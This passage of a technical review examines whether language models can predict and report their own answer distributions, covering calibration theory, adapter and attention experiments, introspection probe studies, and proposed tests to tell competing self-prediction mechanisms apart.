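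Nakkiran and colleagues don't claim that such a model will report its distribution when asked, or that every calibrated model can predict itself. Self-prediction should lead to calibration, but something else might too. The argument is also weaker for the complete distribution than for the largest group. The first theorem extends to both, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain that the adjustments needed for the complete distribution form too large a family for a model to learn efficiently, so the assumption in the second step no longer applies. The theory therefore gives little reason to think that a model has accurate information about its second and third most likely answers.

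### Tests on base, assistant and reasoning answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of the question sets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them, using a language model where simple text matching was not enough.

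| Type of model and answer | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, short answer or full sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters |
| Base model, step-by-step reasoning | May fail | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned model, any style | May fail | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

The theory makes a firm prediction only in the first row. It allows calibration to fail in the other two rows but doesn't require it, so those results are weaker support. Instruction tuning often rewards a model for giving preferred answers instead of for assigning the right probability to a text, and the first theorem does not apply to that kind of training. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models fits this account. The base model and a version finetuned on example replies were better calibrated than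 a version trained further on pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better.

Step-by-step reasoning should break the mechanism for a different reason. The model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. On grade-school mathematics, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

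The most direct test of self-prediction used small adapters, sets of extra weights trained while the original network stays fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, each with three answer styles, for a total of 15 cases. They sampled 50 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, reduced each to its final answer, and trained an adapter to output that final answer immediately. For step-by-step answers, the adapter had to skip the reasoning and still reproduce how often the model would reach each result. They measured the KL divergence between the model's real distribution and the adapter's on 2,000 problems held out of training.

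Cases with a small divergence also had low calibration error. The cases with a large divergence were the step-by-step ones and the smallest model answering in full sentences. This agrees with the conjecture, but it is limited evidence about self-reports. When a model already answers in a word or a number, the adapter only has to keep doing what the model does. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking for a property. The training data also contained 50 samples per problem, so the adapters saw frequencies and not just the most likely answer. Without a comparison adapter on another model, the result doesn't show whether the information came from inside the network or from the examples.

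A model can also be badly calibrated to the truth and still predict itself accurately, as in the earlier "Sydney" example. The overconfidence of instruction-tuned models therefore does not imply that they have lost information about their own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on question sets that concentrate on common misconceptions, because such sets are unlike most of the training text. The GPT models that Binder and colleagues finetuned had all been instruction-tuned, and the theory makes no prediction about them.

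If the conjecture is right, pretraining favors a network that represents, before its first token, how likely its answer is to fall into a certain group. This probability is a sum over many possible answers, so it resembles a weighted mixture more than the simulation of a single answer. But the network would need it while answering the object-level prompt, and the conjecture doesn't imply that the network can also use it when a hypothetical question quotes that prompt.

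### Attention in a model predicting its own reasoning

Very few experiments examine a network's internal activity while it predicts its own answer. *Me, Myself, and π* reports one that used Qwen3-32B and the ethical dilemmas described earlier. The researchers compared a direct run, in which the model answered immediately, with a predictive run, in which it predicted what its "future self" would answer.

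The researchers first applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which answer each layer would produce. In the example they print, the two runs diverge at layer 60. They then examined attention, the mechanism by which the network, at each position in a text, combines information from that position and others, using weights that add up to one. At the last token of the direct run, the weight on that token itself was 0.059. In the predictive run it was 0.008, and attention was spread more widely over the prompt. Putting the predictive run's attention pattern into the direct run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two runs' scores for the actions.

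They call this spreading "attention diffusion" and support it by comparing the entropy of the attention weights in the two runs. Entropy is higher when the weights are more evenly spread. In the text, they write that entropy should be lower in the predictive run, but in the figure caption they treat higher entropy as the sign of spreading. The caption fits the rest of the argument, so "lower" is probably a mistake. The average difference in entropy was 0.53 and was consistent across the dilemmas.

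The swap is causal evidence that attention at this layer influences the answer, although about three-quarters of the difference remains unexplained. But it is not evidence of self-simulation. The predictive prompt is longer than the direct one, so attention has more tokens to spread over regardless of what the model is doing. The researchers' interpretation, that the model analyzes the dilemma more broadly, doesn't require it to represent its future answer either. The control suggested earlier, a prompt that asks for careful thought without mentioning a future self, would also be useful here if it were as long as the predictive prompt.

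### Information that is present but unreported

A model can give a poor self-report even when its network contains the information. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 32B a list of nine sentences and altered the model's internal activity while it read one of them, without changing the text. They then asked it which sentence was affected. On the same trials, they used a linear probe to find the sentence from the network's activity at the position just before the answer.

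| Stage of pretraining | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was easy to extract at the right position, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. The gap also depended on the details of the test. When Rubin and colleagues altered the released model's activity at layer 6 instead of layer 0, its answers were right only 37.7% of the time.

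Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found parts of the network that may produce such a gap. They altered the activity at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked three smaller models which position, if any, had been altered. Attention consists of many units called heads. One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, helped select the position that the model reported. Another 32 heads in the middle layers, the gate heads, influenced whether it reported any position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from an undisturbed run, the models tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still supplied the location.

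Both studies concern large artificial disturbances, not the probabilities of a model's answers, but they make it easier to see how a network could hold a weighted set of answers and fail to report it. If self-prediction works in a similar way, finetuning may mainly connect existing information to the reply. That could help explain why training on the most likely answers improves reports of anything else. Neither study tested this explanation.

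The opposite mistake is to find information with a probe and assume that the model uses it. Rubin and colleagues warn against this. Even in an untrained network with random weights, their probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. A researcher who trained a probe to read "60% cat, 30% bear" from a network would therefore need an untrained network as a control. A second control would be a probe given only the words of the prompt, since such probes matched the models on some tasks that Singh and colleagues re-examined.

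### Experiments that would separate the four processes

The simplest test that needs only the models' outputs is to look at the letter probabilities on individual prompts instead of averaging them in bins. A model that simulates a single answer and reads the letter from it should give probabilities close to 0 or 100% on almost every prompt. If "a" and "e" often receive 70% and 30% on the same prompt, the model is not just reading a letter from one answer.

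It is harder to tell a weighted mixture from an uncertain favourite, because both produce graded reports. One approach is to use prompts where a clear favourite competes with many unlikely answers that share a second letter. Suppose a model names "cat" 30% of the time and each of fourteen other animals, such as "bear", "deer" and "seal", 5% of the time. The second letter is then "e" in 70% of answers, although "cat" is six times as likely as any other animal. A model that uses a weighted mixture should report mostly "e", while one that guesses its favourite should report mostly "a".

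This test could fail if the network's information is so poor that it often mistakes one of the fourteen for the favourite. A second test avoids that problem by sorting prompts by the reported probability and checking the temperature-zero answer. If a network reports 70% "a" because it is 70% sure of its favourite's letter, that letter should be "a" on about 70% of those prompts. If it reports 70% because "a" animals make up 70% of its answers, the temperature-zero letter should nearly always be "a". These are the predictions for models that have gone through self-prediction training:

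| Process | Report on the "cat" and fourteen others | Temperature-zero letter is "a" when the report is 70% "a" | Outside model with the same training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer simulation | Nearly 100% "a" | Few such reports | Less accurate |
| Weighted mixture | 30% "a", 70% "e" | Nearly always | Less accurate |
| Uncertain favourite | Mostly "a" | About 70% of the time | Less accurate |
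| General picture | Same as for other models | About 70% of the time | Equally accurate |

A mixture with errors would fall between the second and third rows, so a result of 85% would not settle the question. Researchers who have kept their sampled reports and temperature-zero answers could run this check without new training.

Other tests would change the network directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes were different. To test this for self-prediction, a researcher could ask Llama 70B about a list that leads it to "cat" and look for a layer whose activity indicates that word. The researcher would then replace this activity with activity from a list that leads to "dog", leaving the question unchanged. If the reported second letter changes from "a" to "o", the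 report depends on an internally computed answer.

Researchers could test whether alternatives contribute to the report by weakening the trace of "bear". Under single-answer simulation, this should have no effect, because "bear" plays no part in the report. Under a mixture, the more they weaken the trace, the more the probability of "e" should fall. It would also fall with an uncertain favourite, so this experiment can't replace the behavioural tests.

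A model that relies on a general picture of what models usually say could also pass the "cat" and "dog" test, since it might represent the word "cat" on the way to its answer. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the model's behaviour. For example, a small amount of finetuning without hypothetical questions could make the model more likely to name "bear" after certain lists. Reports based on a general picture should then stay the same, while reports produced by the other three processes should shift towards "e". Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reports matched its changed behaviour more often than its old behaviour, which is some evidence against a general picture, but they scored only the most likely answer. Repeating the experiment with full distributions would show whether the reported probabilities move by the right amount.
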